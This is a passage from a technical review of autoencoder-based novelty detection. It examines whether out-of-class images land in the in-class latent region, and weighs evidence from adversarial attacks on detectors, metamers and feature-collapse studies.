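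The figure is better evidence that out-of-class inputs land near the in-distribution region than that they land inside it. It shows the coordinates one at a time, and in the first example, each coordinate can look almost perfectly confined even though hardly any whole code lies in the cube. Park and colleagues don't report the share of whole codes inside M or their latent distances. Either number would have settled the question, and they could have calculated both from the codes they already had.

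Plots of individual coordinates also don't show how the coordinates relate to each other. Suppose two-dimensional in-class codes are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, while out-of-class codes are spread evenly along its diagonal, where z₁ = z₂. Each coordinate then has the same histogram in both groups. But the out-of-class codes lie on a line with no area, so a test that compares z₁ with z₂ would separate nearly all of them from the in-class codes.

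For the same reason, the plots cannot show whether a horse's code is close to any truck's. The cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners and contains a few thousand training codes, so two groups of codes can both lie inside it and still be far apart. Feature collapse, in which out-of-class and in-class inputs receive nearly the same code, is a much stronger condition than landing in M. Testing for it requires measuring distances between whole codes.

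### Far from the in-class codes and still reconstructed

About fifteen months before these histograms, a study of simpler autoencoders had suggested the opposite. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) noticed that their networks sometimes reconstructed unfamiliar digits better than familiar ones. One network, trained on handwritten zeros with a 16-number code, reconstructed some other digits with less error than at least 48% of the test zeros.

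They proposed that such inputs lie near the surface of images that the autoencoder can reproduce, but in a part of it far from any training sample. Latent distance can then detect inputs that reconstruction error misses, as with the input 5 and the encoder 2x − 1 earlier.

To test the idea, Denouden and colleagues took each MNIST digit in turn as the known class and trained autoencoders with ten code lengths from 2 to 798. They added the two kinds of evidence together:

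novelty(x) = α · D_M(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x, G(E(x)))

Here ℓ is the reconstruction loss, and α and β are the reciprocals of the standard deviations of D_M and ℓ, respectively, over held-out in-class digits. This scaling keeps either term from dominating the other and requires no out-of-class data.

Their main measure was the share of out-of-class digits that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of in-class digits. Some of their results from 2018 show how much the benefit varied:

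| Known digit | Code length | Missed, reconstruction error alone | Missed, combined score | AUROC, error alone | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.8% | 1.4% | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 16 | 100% | 26.3% | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 8 | 32 | 100% | 43.0% | 0.770 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 2 | 27.2% | 65.6% | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 798 | 50.0% | 72.6% | 0.905 | 0.802 |

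Even at the code length where reconstruction error worked best, the combined score missed fewer novelties for eight of the ten digits. The exceptions were 1, which left almost no room for improvement, and 5. The combined score tended to do badly with very long codes, perhaps partly because of the covariance estimate. The layers before the bottleneck reduce an image to 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 numbers (assuming the usual 2-by-2 pooling), so a code of 798 numbers can contain only 98 independent ones, and its covariance matrix is singular or nearly so.

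Adding D_M could not have helped so much if every out-of-class code had landed among the in-class codes, so many must have been unusually far from the in-class mean. But with 8 as the known digit, the best combined score still missed 43% of the other digits, so many of their codes were probably not far from that mean.

The two studies used different systems, so their results do not contradict each other outright. Denouden and colleagues had no latent discriminator and no target region, so training for reconstruction determined where in-class codes fell. Their results count against a general rule that deep encoders map unfamiliar inputs into the in-class region, but do not show what happens in a system trained to fill a cube. Denouden and colleagues also found that dense and convolutional networks of various depths reconstructed some novel inputs well, but they did not report how the position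 of the codes changed with depth.

In 2025, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on a few MNIST digits. They decoded points across the latent plane, passed each decoded image through the network again, and mapped the resulting error with the in-class codes plotted on top. They used the map to pick a point, (−4.2, −5.2), whose decoded image is an anomaly that the network reconstructs. This method proves that such inputs exist, but it doesn't show whether a camera would ever record one.

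### Measurements of overlap in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly measure how well a score separates in-class codes from out-of-class codes, rather than the share of out-of-class codes that falls in a fixed region. Their results range from heavy overlap between the two groups to a clear advantage for latent space.

Ascarate and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour test to photographs from a Mars rover, with unusual terrain as the novelty, and to images of galaxies, with those that volunteers had called odd. They also ran it directly on the pixels, which shows how much of the separation exists before any encoding:

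| Where the test measures distance | AUROC, Mars | AUROC, galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.669 | 0.740 |
| Autoencoder codes | 0.681 | 0.754 |
| Variational autoencoder codes | 0.664 | 0.741 |

With AUROCs this low, in-class and novel inputs overlap a great deal in both latent and pixel space, and the differences between the rows are too small to interpret without repeated runs. The latent AUROCs alone are therefore not evidence that the encoder mapped the novel inputs into the in-distribution region.

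*Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for simulated or measured spectra of light that passes through exoplanet atmospheres. Every detection method in the study, including Local Outlier Factor, which is related to nearest-neighbour methods, separated anomalous planets better in an autoencoder's latent space than in the original spectra. An encoder can therefore increase the separation between in-class and out-of-class inputs, as well as preserve or reduce it.

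Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled codes from both groups. In a medical imaging task, *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.61 for a logistic classifier on the codes of a baseline autoencoder, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.72 that includes chance. The same classifier reached 0.85 on codes from an autoencoder trained with an extra term based on relations between images. But a logistic classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so it would score about 0.5 if out-of-class codes sat in a tight cluster at the centre of the cube with in-class codes all around them, even though the norm alone would separate the groups perfectly. A low score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence of overlap unless a classifier with a curved boundary also scores low.

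*Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) proposes two measures for variational autoencoders, with MNIST as the known data and Fashion-MNIST as the unknown. The first uses the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution and the prior, which is the distribution that training pulls codes towards, and subtracts the in-class average from the out-of-class average. The second does the same with entropy, which measures how widely the encoder spreads its output. Positive values of both are desirable, as signs that the encoder does not confidently assign unfamiliar inputs to plausible in-class codes. But the two measures can conflict. With a standard normal prior, an encoder that widens its output towards a standard deviation of 1 raises the entropy but lowers the divergence, unless the means also move away from the origin.

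### Controls

If out-of-class codes do lie in M, the cause may be training, the architecture or the scale of the numbers. A few comparisons can separate the effect of training from the other two.

The most informative control is an untrained encoder with the same architecture and random initial weights. If a linear encoder has independent normal weights with mean 0 and variance 1/3072, and an image's 3,072 pixel values have a mean square of 0.25, then each coordinate of the code is normal with standard deviation √(3072 × (1/3072) × 0.25) = 0.5, as in the first example. About 95% of the coordinates lie within the bounds before any training, whether the image shows a truck, a horse or noise, so a histogram could appear to support the claim even when the encoder has learned nothing.

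Training a shallow encoder tests whether depth is necessary for out-of-class inputs to land in region M. The code length, decoder, M and training losses should stay the same. The in-class codes must still fill M, because the comparison is meaningless if the shallow encoder fails to learn the known class.

Noise inputs show whether the effect depends on the content of the image. Random pixels can serve as noise, but they also differ from photographs in brightness and contrast. Shuffling the pixels of each horse image preserves both and destroys the shapes. If shuffled images land in M as often as intact ones, resemblance to trucks does not explain the effect.

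The check needs several random seeds because encoders with the same training loss can map unfamiliar inputs differently. A designer can train five encoders that differ only in their seed and report the share in M for each. A gap between deep and shallow encoders means little if it is smaller than the spread across seeds.

Park and colleagues report none of these controls. They describe a single encoder architecture, and the only architectural comparison in their supplement is between two ways of downsampling the image, not between encoder depths. They also applied spectral normalisation to all their networks, including the encoder, which divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value and so limits how far the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. This could help keep unfamiliar codes near M for reasons unrelated to adversarial vulnerability, so training the same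 encoder without spectral normalisation would be a useful further control.

Mundt and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison in 2019, although they studied classifiers with ten known classes. They trained two variational networks on Fashion-MNIST with the same 14-layer encoder design and 60-number codes. One learned only to classify, while the other also had a decoder and learned to reconstruct the images. With thresholds that accepted about 95% of in-class images, the density test rejected 47% of CIFAR-10 images in the first network and 93% in the second. For photographs of house numbers, it rejected 32% and 89%. Mundt and colleagues report no spread over seeds, but the gaps are large, and encoder depth cannot explain them because it was the same in both networks.

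## How far adversarial attacks support the explanation

The adversarial attacks that Park and colleagues cite were on classifiers, but other researchers have attacked novelty detectors directly. Their results show how vulnerable these detectors are and help us judge whether that vulnerability implies anything about unaltered inputs.

### How to attack a novelty detector

Lo, Oza and Patel built a benchmark of such attacks in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*. Their main attack is PGD, applied to the reconstruction error. Let y = 1 for an in-class image and y = −1 for an out-of-class one, and let the attacker's objective be

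L(x) = y · ‖G(E(x)) − x‖

The attacker starts from the original image and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size and Proj enforces the limit ε. Because y changes sign between the two groups, the same rule raises the error of in-class images and lowers the error of out-of-class ones. The attacker must know the network's weights to compute the gradient, and must know which group each image belongs to.

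A network small enough to calculate by hand shows the steps. Suppose images have two pixels, and in the known class both have nearly the same brightness. The encoder averages the two pixels, E(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder gives both pixels that average. The squared error is then (x₁ − x₂)²/2. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the attack on one out-of-class image runs as follows:

| Step | Image | Code | Squared error |
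|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.320 |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25), returned to (0.80, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.180 |

For an in-class image, the attack works in the opposite direction. Two steps change the image from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.3) and raise its error from 0.005 to 0.045.

In both attacks, the attacker changes only the difference between the pixels, which does not affect the code. The reconstruction stays fixed, and the error changes because the input moves towards or away from it. A successful attack on reconstruction error is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the encoder is sensitive.

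### Results without a defence

In their 2021 benchmark, Lo and colleagues first attacked a plain autoencoder whose encoder had four convolutional layers. They used the three datasets described earlier, plus MVTec-AD, which has photographs of manufactured objects and textures with and without defects, and ShanghaiTech, which has video from 13 scenes. They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Collection | Limit ε | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, transferred attack |
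|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.790 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.227 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.595 |
| ShanghaiTech | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.220 |

PGD reverses the ranking of in-class and out-of-class images almost completely. On MNIST, the one exception is the digit 1, which raises the average. With 1 as the known class, AUROC under attack was still 0.463, but for each of the other nine digits it was 0.026 or less.

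In the last column, the attacker did not have the weights of the detector under test. Lo and colleagues designed the perturbations against another detector, GPND, and tested the plain autoencoder on the resulting images. This attack was much weaker on MNIST and had little effect on MVTec-AD, but it still reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10, where the detector was barely better than chance even without the attack.

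They then applied PGD to six more detectors, all with the same encoder and decoder layout:

| Detector | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.550 | 0.034 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.552 | 0.073 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.973 | 0.056 | 0.555 | 0.051 |
| ALOCC | 0.961 | 0.141 | 0.551 | 0.037 |
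| GPND | 0.946 | 0.128 | 0.559 | 0.027 |
| ARAE | 0.965 | 0.133 | 0.578 | 0.087 |
| Puzzle-AE | 0.967 | 0.295 | 0.544 | 0.141 |

GPND is the closest of these to the design of Park and colleagues, because it has one discriminator for codes and another for images, but these gave it little protection. ARAE and Puzzle-AE include adversarial examples in their training. Puzzle-AE resisted the attacks best, though its ranking was still mostly reversed. Because the detectors share a layout, they are easier to compare, but the experiment cannot show whether a deeper encoder is more vulnerable than a shallow one.

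### Two effects in one number

These AUROCs combine the effect of raising in-class errors with the effect of lowering out-of-class errors. Only the lowering resembles Park and colleagues' argument, in which an out-of-class input passes for a known one. Lo and colleagues also altered each group separately, leaving the other untouched:

| Images altered | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
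| None | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.550 |
| Out-of-class only | 0.939 | 0.788 | 0.332 |
| In-class only | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.111 |
| Both | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 |

On MNIST, altering only the out-of-class images lowered AUROC by 0.025, while altering only the in-class images lowered it by 0.797. Most of the fall on MNIST therefore comes from making known digits look novel. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, but the attack on in-class images is still stronger.

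Arithmetic on a digit image suggests why. Suppose the reconstruction stays fixed and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. An in-class digit has a squared error of 6, and 950 of its pixels are black background that the decoder reproduces exactly. Brightening each of those pixels by 0.1 adds 950 × 0.01 = 9.5, which raises the total to 15.5. An out-of-class digit has an error of 0.8 at each of 30 pixels where the decoder has left out a stroke, for a total squared error of 19.2. The attacker can reduce each of those errors only to 0.7, which lowers the total to 14.7.

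Altering only the in-class digit raises its error from 6 to 15.5, still below the out-of-class digit's 19.2. Altering only the out-of-class digit lowers its error to 14.7, still above the in-class digit's 6. Altering both reverses the order, with errors of 15.5 for the in-class digit and 14.7 for the out-of-class digit. The example is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because a real network would respond to the added noise. It also suggests why out-of-class photographs are easier to hide than digits. If a colour image has an error of 0.1 at each of its 3,072 values, a change of 8/255 per value can remove just over half of its squared error.

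Another attack in the benchmark altered only a frame one pixel wide around each image, by up to 160/255 per pixel on MNIST. It reduced AUROC to 0.014, lower than PGD did. The frame has 124 pixels, so if the decoder leaves the border black, the attack can add about 49 to the squared error of an in-class digit, wherever the digit's latent code lies.

In-class codes do move under some of these attacks. With a full-strength frame, Lo and colleagues found that the plain autoencoder no longer produced recognisable digits from in-class images, though it still captured the shape of out-of-class ones. They also tested an attack on the code itself, with the objective

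L(x) = y · ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the original image. It lowered AUROC to 0.773 on MNIST, 0.715 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.433 on CIFAR-10, much less than the attack on reconstruction error did. For an in-class image, this objective rewards moving the code away from its starting point. For an out-of-class image, y = −1, so it rewards keeping the code where it was. As written, the attack never tries to carry an out-of-class code into the in-class region.

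### Low error and a code inside M

An attack on out-of-class images can succeed without putting their codes in M. In Park and colleagues' design, the decoder should reconstruct a horse whose code lies in M as a truck, which gives a large error. To get a small error, an attacker must either make the decoder reproduce the horse or make the horse's pixels more like the truck's, and a limit of 8/255 barely allows the second.

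The reconstructions in the benchmark fit the first of these routes. With 2 as the known digit and a large limit of 76/255, Lo and colleagues found that the undefended autoencoder reconstructed attacked images of other digits reasonably well instead of turning them into 2s. This autoencoder had no target region like the cube, so the result does not contradict Park and colleagues. But their argument concerns codes that the decoder turns into the known class, whereas this detector missed novelties because it reconstructed them.

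Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) attacked only anomalous inputs in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*. Their data came from a testbed for industrial control systems. The anomalies were periods of deliberate physical attack, which an adversary has an obvious motive to disguise as normal operation. One method added random vectors to a reading and kept any that lowered its reconstruction error. The other followed the gradient and weakened detection more. Both methods pushed inputs in the relevant direction, from out-of-class towards normal, but they were again designed to lower the error rather than to reach a particular place in latent space.

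### Moving a code to a chosen place

The best evidence that small changes can carry a code into another class comes from classifiers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with a source image and a guide image from a different class. They then searched for a slightly altered source whose internal features matched those of the guide:

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x_guide)‖² subject to ‖x − x_source‖∞ < δ

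Here φ(x) is the list of values in a chosen layer of the network. With δ = 10/255, the changes were very hard to see. Sabour and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random pairs of photographs, using a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the image the guide's label in 95% of cases.

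Unlike most attack studies, Sabour and colleagues also checked where the altered image's features lay. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class, and in 95% they shared at least two. The researchers then fitted a local probability model to features near the guide and compared the directions from each point to its neighbours. By both tests, the altered images were typical of natural images in that part of feature space.

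This result is much stricter than placing a code somewhere inside a 100-dimensional cube, and it strongly supports the premise that deep encoders can be adversarially sensitive, but not the conclusion that unaltered images already land among the codes of another class. Only 8% of the altered images remained closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. The attack moved the rest a long way, so their original codes were somewhere else. The network had also learned to separate the classes of most of these source images, so the experiment does not show where it would place a class it had never seen.

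Encoders trained for reconstruction may be harder to manipulate in this way. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) reports that autoencoders used as added modules have inherent robustness to adversarial examples, perhaps because they rely on robust features. This robustness is compatible with the collapse of AUROC in the benchmark, because an attacker can greatly change the reconstruction error while changing the code only slightly. But it makes the vulnerability of classifiers a less reliable guide to how E behaves.

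### Attacks on familiarity scores

Some novelty scores depend only on the encoder's side of a network, so an attack on them is closer to an attack on latent distance. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier trained on 20 classes of photograph from TinyImageNet and tested on 180 others. Familiarity is the largest of the classifier's 20 class scores before softmax, which should be low for an unknown image.

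This method had an AUROC of 0.83 on unaltered images. Enevoldsen and colleagues then altered only the images of unknown classes to make them look familiar, changing each pixel by at most 0.07. A single gradient step reduced AUROC to 0.12, and an iterative attack reduced it to 0.01. Altering only the images of known classes to make them look novel was less effective. A single step with a limit of 0.04 per pixel reduced AUROC to 0.34, and an iterative attack with a limit of 0.07 reduced it to 0.06.

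This is the reverse of the pattern in the autoencoder benchmark, and much of the difference comes from how the two methods score novelty. With 20 class scores, an attacker can make an unknown image look known by raising just one of them, but must keep all 20 low to make a known image look unknown. With an autoencoder, an attacker can make a known image look novel by adding noise that the decoder cannot reproduce, but can make a novel image look known only if the decoder's output matches the input. How easily an attacker can hide an out-of-class input therefore depends heavily on the score, as well as on the encoder.

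To make novel images hard to separate from known ones, the attacker also has to know which images are novel. When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the familiarity of every image, the median score rose above the 99th percentile of the original scores. But the change largely preserved AUROC because the known images also became more familiar, so their ranking relative to the novel images changed little.

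*Open-set Adversarial Defense* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2020) attacked OpenMax, a method that adds an "unknown" class to a classifier. With six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.515. This drop is weaker evidence that unknown images can be made to look known, because the attack altered both groups. For an unknown image, it lowered the network's confidence in the known class the network had predicted, which could move the image towards another known class or make it look more unknown. The one-step attack behind these figures also had a perturbation limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the limit in the autoencoder benchmark if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the attack destroyed the information that separated the groups, rather than making each group look like the other.

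### From attacked inputs to unaltered ones

The experiment on familiarity scores is the clearest evidence that vulnerability to attacks does not imply failure on ordinary inputs. The same trained network scored unknown images as less familiar than known ones in 83% of pairs when the unknown images were unaltered, but in only 1% when they were attacked.

In the benchmark of Lo and colleagues, the plain autoencoder's performance under attack also gives almost no indication of how it treats ordinary novelties. Its AUROC under PGD was between 0.032 and 0.088 on all five collections, while its AUROC on unaltered images ranged from 0.523 to 0.964. However, these AUROCs are based on reconstruction error and do not show where the codes lie. A detector that worked exactly as Park and colleagues describe could still have a high AUROC on unaltered images, because the decoder would turn out-of-class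 codes in M into the wrong images.

In high dimensions, an encoder can map very few inputs into M even when a small change would carry almost any input there. Park and colleagues therefore could not conclude that many ordinary images are mapped into M just because small changes can carry almost any image into it. Suppose inputs consist of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and the encoder maps an input into M whenever its first number exceeds 4. Only about 3 inputs in 100,000 meet this condition. But a typical input has a norm of about 55 (√3072) and a first number near 0, so a change of about 4, or 7% of its norm, is enough to carry it into M. Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, but the example shows that a set can be close to nearly every input and still contain very few of them.

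If small adversarial changes can move an out-of-class code into M, they may equally move an in-class code out, and the benchmark's attacks were more effective on in-class images. Sensitivity alone therefore gives no reason to expect the codes of unaltered images to gather inside M. That would require another cause, such as the training loss, the scale of the encoder's output or the encoder's failure to respond to unfamiliar content.

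These attack results date from 2016 to 2023 and concern encoders trained on the known class or on labelled categories. They should not be applied directly to detectors that use a frozen backbone, meaning a network pretrained on a large collection of other images. Training on the known class does not shape the backbone's features, so its sensitivity and the position of its out-of-class codes need to be measured separately.

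### An experiment that would test the inference

The comparison of a robust encoder with a more sensitive one, proposed earlier as the most direct test, is fair only if both reconstruct the known class equally well. A designer could run it as follows:

1. Train a series of encoders with the same architecture, code length, target region M and in-class data. Vary how strongly training penalises sensitivity, and use several random seeds at each level.
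2. Keep only encoders with similar reconstruction errors on held-out in-class images, and check that their in-class codes fill M to the same extent.
3. Use PGD to find the largest change in the code that an attacker can cause within a fixed ε, for in-class and out-of-class images separately.
4. Encode unaltered out-of-class images and compare the share of codes in M with the sensitivity from step 3.

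Matching the reconstruction error matters because an encoder can become less sensitive by discarding information. It would then reconstruct the known class worse, and more out-of-class codes might land in M because the encoder ignored what made those inputs different. Checking that in-class codes fill M guards against a false result from rescaling. Halving every code halves its response to an attack and moves more codes into M without otherwise changing the encoder.

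The designer needs to measure sensitivity on both in-class and out-of-class inputs because adversarial training can affect them differently. When Lo and colleagues trained the plain autoencoder on attacked in-class digits, its AUROC rose from 0.167 to 0.745 against attacks on in-class digits alone, but fell from 0.939 to 0.753 against attacks on out-of-class digits alone. They attribute the fall to overfitting to the attacked in-class images. An encoder that looks robust on the known class may therefore be no more robust on out-of-class inputs, which are the ones that matter for this test.

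For a cube in 100 dimensions, the share in M also needs a tolerance. If in-class codes fill the cube evenly, a code is on average only about 0.01 from the nearest boundary, so a tiny change or a small training error can push it out. It is better to use held-out in-class codes to set a limit on latent distance, as with the other membership tests.

None of the attack studies above made this comparison. Lo and colleagues came closest. Adversarial training raised their autoencoder's AUROC under PGD from 0.051 to 0.357 on MNIST and from 0.088 to 0.368 on Fashion-MNIST. On unaltered images, AUROC barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.961 on MNIST and from 0.892 to 0.890 on Fashion-MNIST. If adversarial sensitivity largely determined how the network treats ordinary novelties, we might expect a larger change. The evidence is weak, though, because codes can move without changing the ranking of reconstruction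 errors, and the trained network was still vulnerable. Lo and colleagues measured how far attacks moved the codes, but not how many unaltered out-of-class codes lay in a fixed in-class region before and after adversarial training.

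## Two other explanations: discarded differences and weak activations

Two properties of trained encoders other than adversarial sensitivity might bring the codes of unaltered images into M. The encoder may discard the features that distinguish a horse from a truck, and so give both similar codes. Or it may have learned to detect the parts of trucks and respond only weakly to a horse, whose code is then small and lies near the centre of the cube. Researchers have studied both properties mainly in classifiers, so they may not carry over to an encoder trained for reconstruction.

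### Two ways to distort distances

If an encoder roughly preserved distances, every pair of inputs x and x′ would satisfy

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for some a well above 0 and some moderate K. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz. Adversarial sensitivity is a failure of the upper bound, which then holds only with a very large K. Excessive invariance is a failure of the lower bound, which then holds only with a close to 0.

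One encoder can fail in both ways. Let E(x₁, x₂) = 100x₁. The inputs (0, 0) and (0.01, 0) are almost identical, but their codes are 0 and 1. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) are a hundred times further apart, but both have the code 0.

A good encoder should ignore some changes, such as film grain or slightly different lighting. It is too invariant only when it ignores a change that matters for the task, and we cannot determine that from pixel distance alone.

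### What a short code has to ignore

Like the linear encoder described earlier, a deep encoder discards differences along some directions, but only locally. Suppose it turns the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into a code of 100 numbers. Wherever the encoder is differentiable, a small step v in pixel space changes the code by approximately Jv, where J is the 100 × 784 matrix of partial derivatives. The rank of J is at most 100, so the directions with Jv = 0 form a space of at least 784 − 100 = 684 dimensions. Along these directions the code does not change to first order. Many encoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If all the other operations are linear, the code stays exactly constant along such a direction until some unit switches on or off.

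The count depends only on the lengths of the input and the code, so it is the same for deep, shallow and untrained encoders. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem, from topology, covers large changes too. It implies that every continuous encoder with a 100-number code gives the same code to at least one pair of opposite points on a sphere of any radius around a grey image in pixel space. So no such encoder can satisfy the lower bound with a > 0 for all inputs, although it may do so for the images that matter.

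An encoder can discard most directions and still give a horse and a truck different codes. A linear encoder that keeps 100 of 784 directions at random preserves on average 100/784, or about 13%, of the squared length of a difference between two images. A difference of length 10 then has a length of about 3.6 in the code, which is easily large enough to detect.

Training changes which directions the encoder keeps. A linear autoencoder trained on trucks keeps the directions in which trucks vary most and discards those in which they hardly vary. A horse differs from every truck partly in ways that trucks never differ from one another, so the encoder discards those differences. The two-pixel encoder attacked earlier, for example, records only average brightness because its in-class images vary in nothing else. It therefore gives the out-of-class image (0.9, 0.1) the same code, 0.5, as the in-class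 image (0.5, 0.5). This mechanism requires neither depth nor adversarial sensitivity.

### Changing the image and keeping the code

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for large changes that a classifier ignores. They built an invertible network F, which turns an image into equally many numbers and can be run backwards without loss. The first C of these numbers, z_s, are the logits, the scores for the C classes before softmax. The classifier ignores the rest, z_n. To build a test image, they took the logits of one image and the remaining numbers ẑ_n of another, then ran the network backwards:

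x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, ẑ_n)

The result has exactly the same logits as the first image, but on MNIST and ImageNet it looked like the second. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the standard network VGG19. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked a non-invertible network, ResNet-152, by searching for images with matching logits. The match was only approximate, but the network failed in the same way.

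In a simpler experiment, they trained an invertible network to distinguish two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. They attribute this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use the rest.

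These constructed images prove that some input resembling a horse has the code of a truck but, like adversarial images, do not show that an ordinary photograph of a horse does. The second image had its own logits before the researchers combined it with the first.

### Metamers

A model metamer is a synthetic input optimised to produce the same activations in a chosen layer as a reference input. Feather and colleagues used metamers in 2023 to compare what networks ignore with what people ignore. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), they tested more than a dozen image networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 classes. People could still recognise some metamers from early layers. Those from late layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell nearly to chance, which is about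 6% with 16 classes. Accuracy fell in the same way for metamers from two hearing models, tested with a set of 793 spoken words.

The late layers therefore give some noise-like images the same code as a photograph of a recognisable object. Two studies from 2025 qualify this result. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that metamers matched to several networks can look natural. Many of the differences that one network discards are therefore specific to it, and two encoders trained on the same truck images may give different non-truck images the same codes as trucks.

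*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images found by SnS, a gradient-free search. For standard networks, other networks classified the late-layer SnS images far more accurately than the late-layer metamers, and the SnS images lay much further from their reference images. The noisy look of metamers is therefore partly a product of the search method, and a method that searches further from the reference image finds larger failures of the lower bound. Both studies concern synthetic images, so neither measures how often a camera would record such an image.

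### Feature collapse

Feature collapse is the most important case for novelty detection because it gives out-of-class inputs nearly the same codes as in-class ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* with two clusters of points in a plane. They trained an unconstrained network to separate the clusters, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the plane onto a single line and mapped a marked point from an empty area onto one of the clusters. A second network, with constraints on how it could distort distances, kept the point separate from the clusters.

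Their main subject was deep kernel learning, which feeds a network's features to a Gaussian process, a model that should become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. The training loss includes the term log det(C + σ²I), where C contains the similarity between the features of each pair of training inputs and σ² is the noise level. For two inputs with similarity k and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k². The term is 0.19 if the features are unrelated (k = 0) and falls to −0.92 if k = 0.9. Minimizing this term therefore pushes the features of training inputs together, and the features of distant inputs can end up among them.

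Van Amersfoort and colleagues then used CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the unknown:

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy on known classes, unconstrained | Accuracy on known classes, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

The unconstrained SV-DKL classified known images well but could not distinguish them from house numbers at all. This 2021 result is closer to Park and colleagues' claim than any metamer is, because the novelties are ordinary photographs. It has two weaknesses as evidence about the cause. The constrained models also used a different architecture, which could account for part of the gain. The two unconstrained models both used VGG-19 but scored 0.498 and 0.876, so the rest of the method matters a great deal.

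Limiting only how strong responses can be does not seem to be enough. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) compared two penalties on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. A one-sided penalty, which discourages only responses that are too strong, did not improve the uncertainty estimates. A two-sided penalty, which also discourages responses that are too weak, improved them significantly.

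Spectral normalisation, which Park and colleagues applied to their encoder, also acts only on the upper bound. If it held K to 1, changing every pixel value by 8/255 could move a code by at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.7. Two in-class codes in the cube are typically 8.2 apart, so an attack this small could not move a code across the cube. The actual K may be larger, because common implementations are only approximate for convolutional layers, and other kinds of layer can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured stretch factors of up to about 12 in single batch normalisation layers of trained networks. Still, spectral normalisation limits the stretching that Park and colleagues' explanation depends on, while leaving the encoder free to discard differences.

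### Does reconstruction training prevent the collapse?

A classifier may forget everything about an image except its label, but an autoencoder has to reconstruct the image. This gives it a lower bound on its own training data. Suppose it reconstructs two inputs x and x′ to within a distance e, and the decoder never stretches the distance between two codes by more than a factor L. By the triangle inequality,

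‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2e) / L

If two trucks are 10 apart in pixel space, e = 1 and L = 2, their codes must be at least 4 apart. The encoder therefore cannot map two clearly different trucks to the same code if the decoder reconstructs both well.

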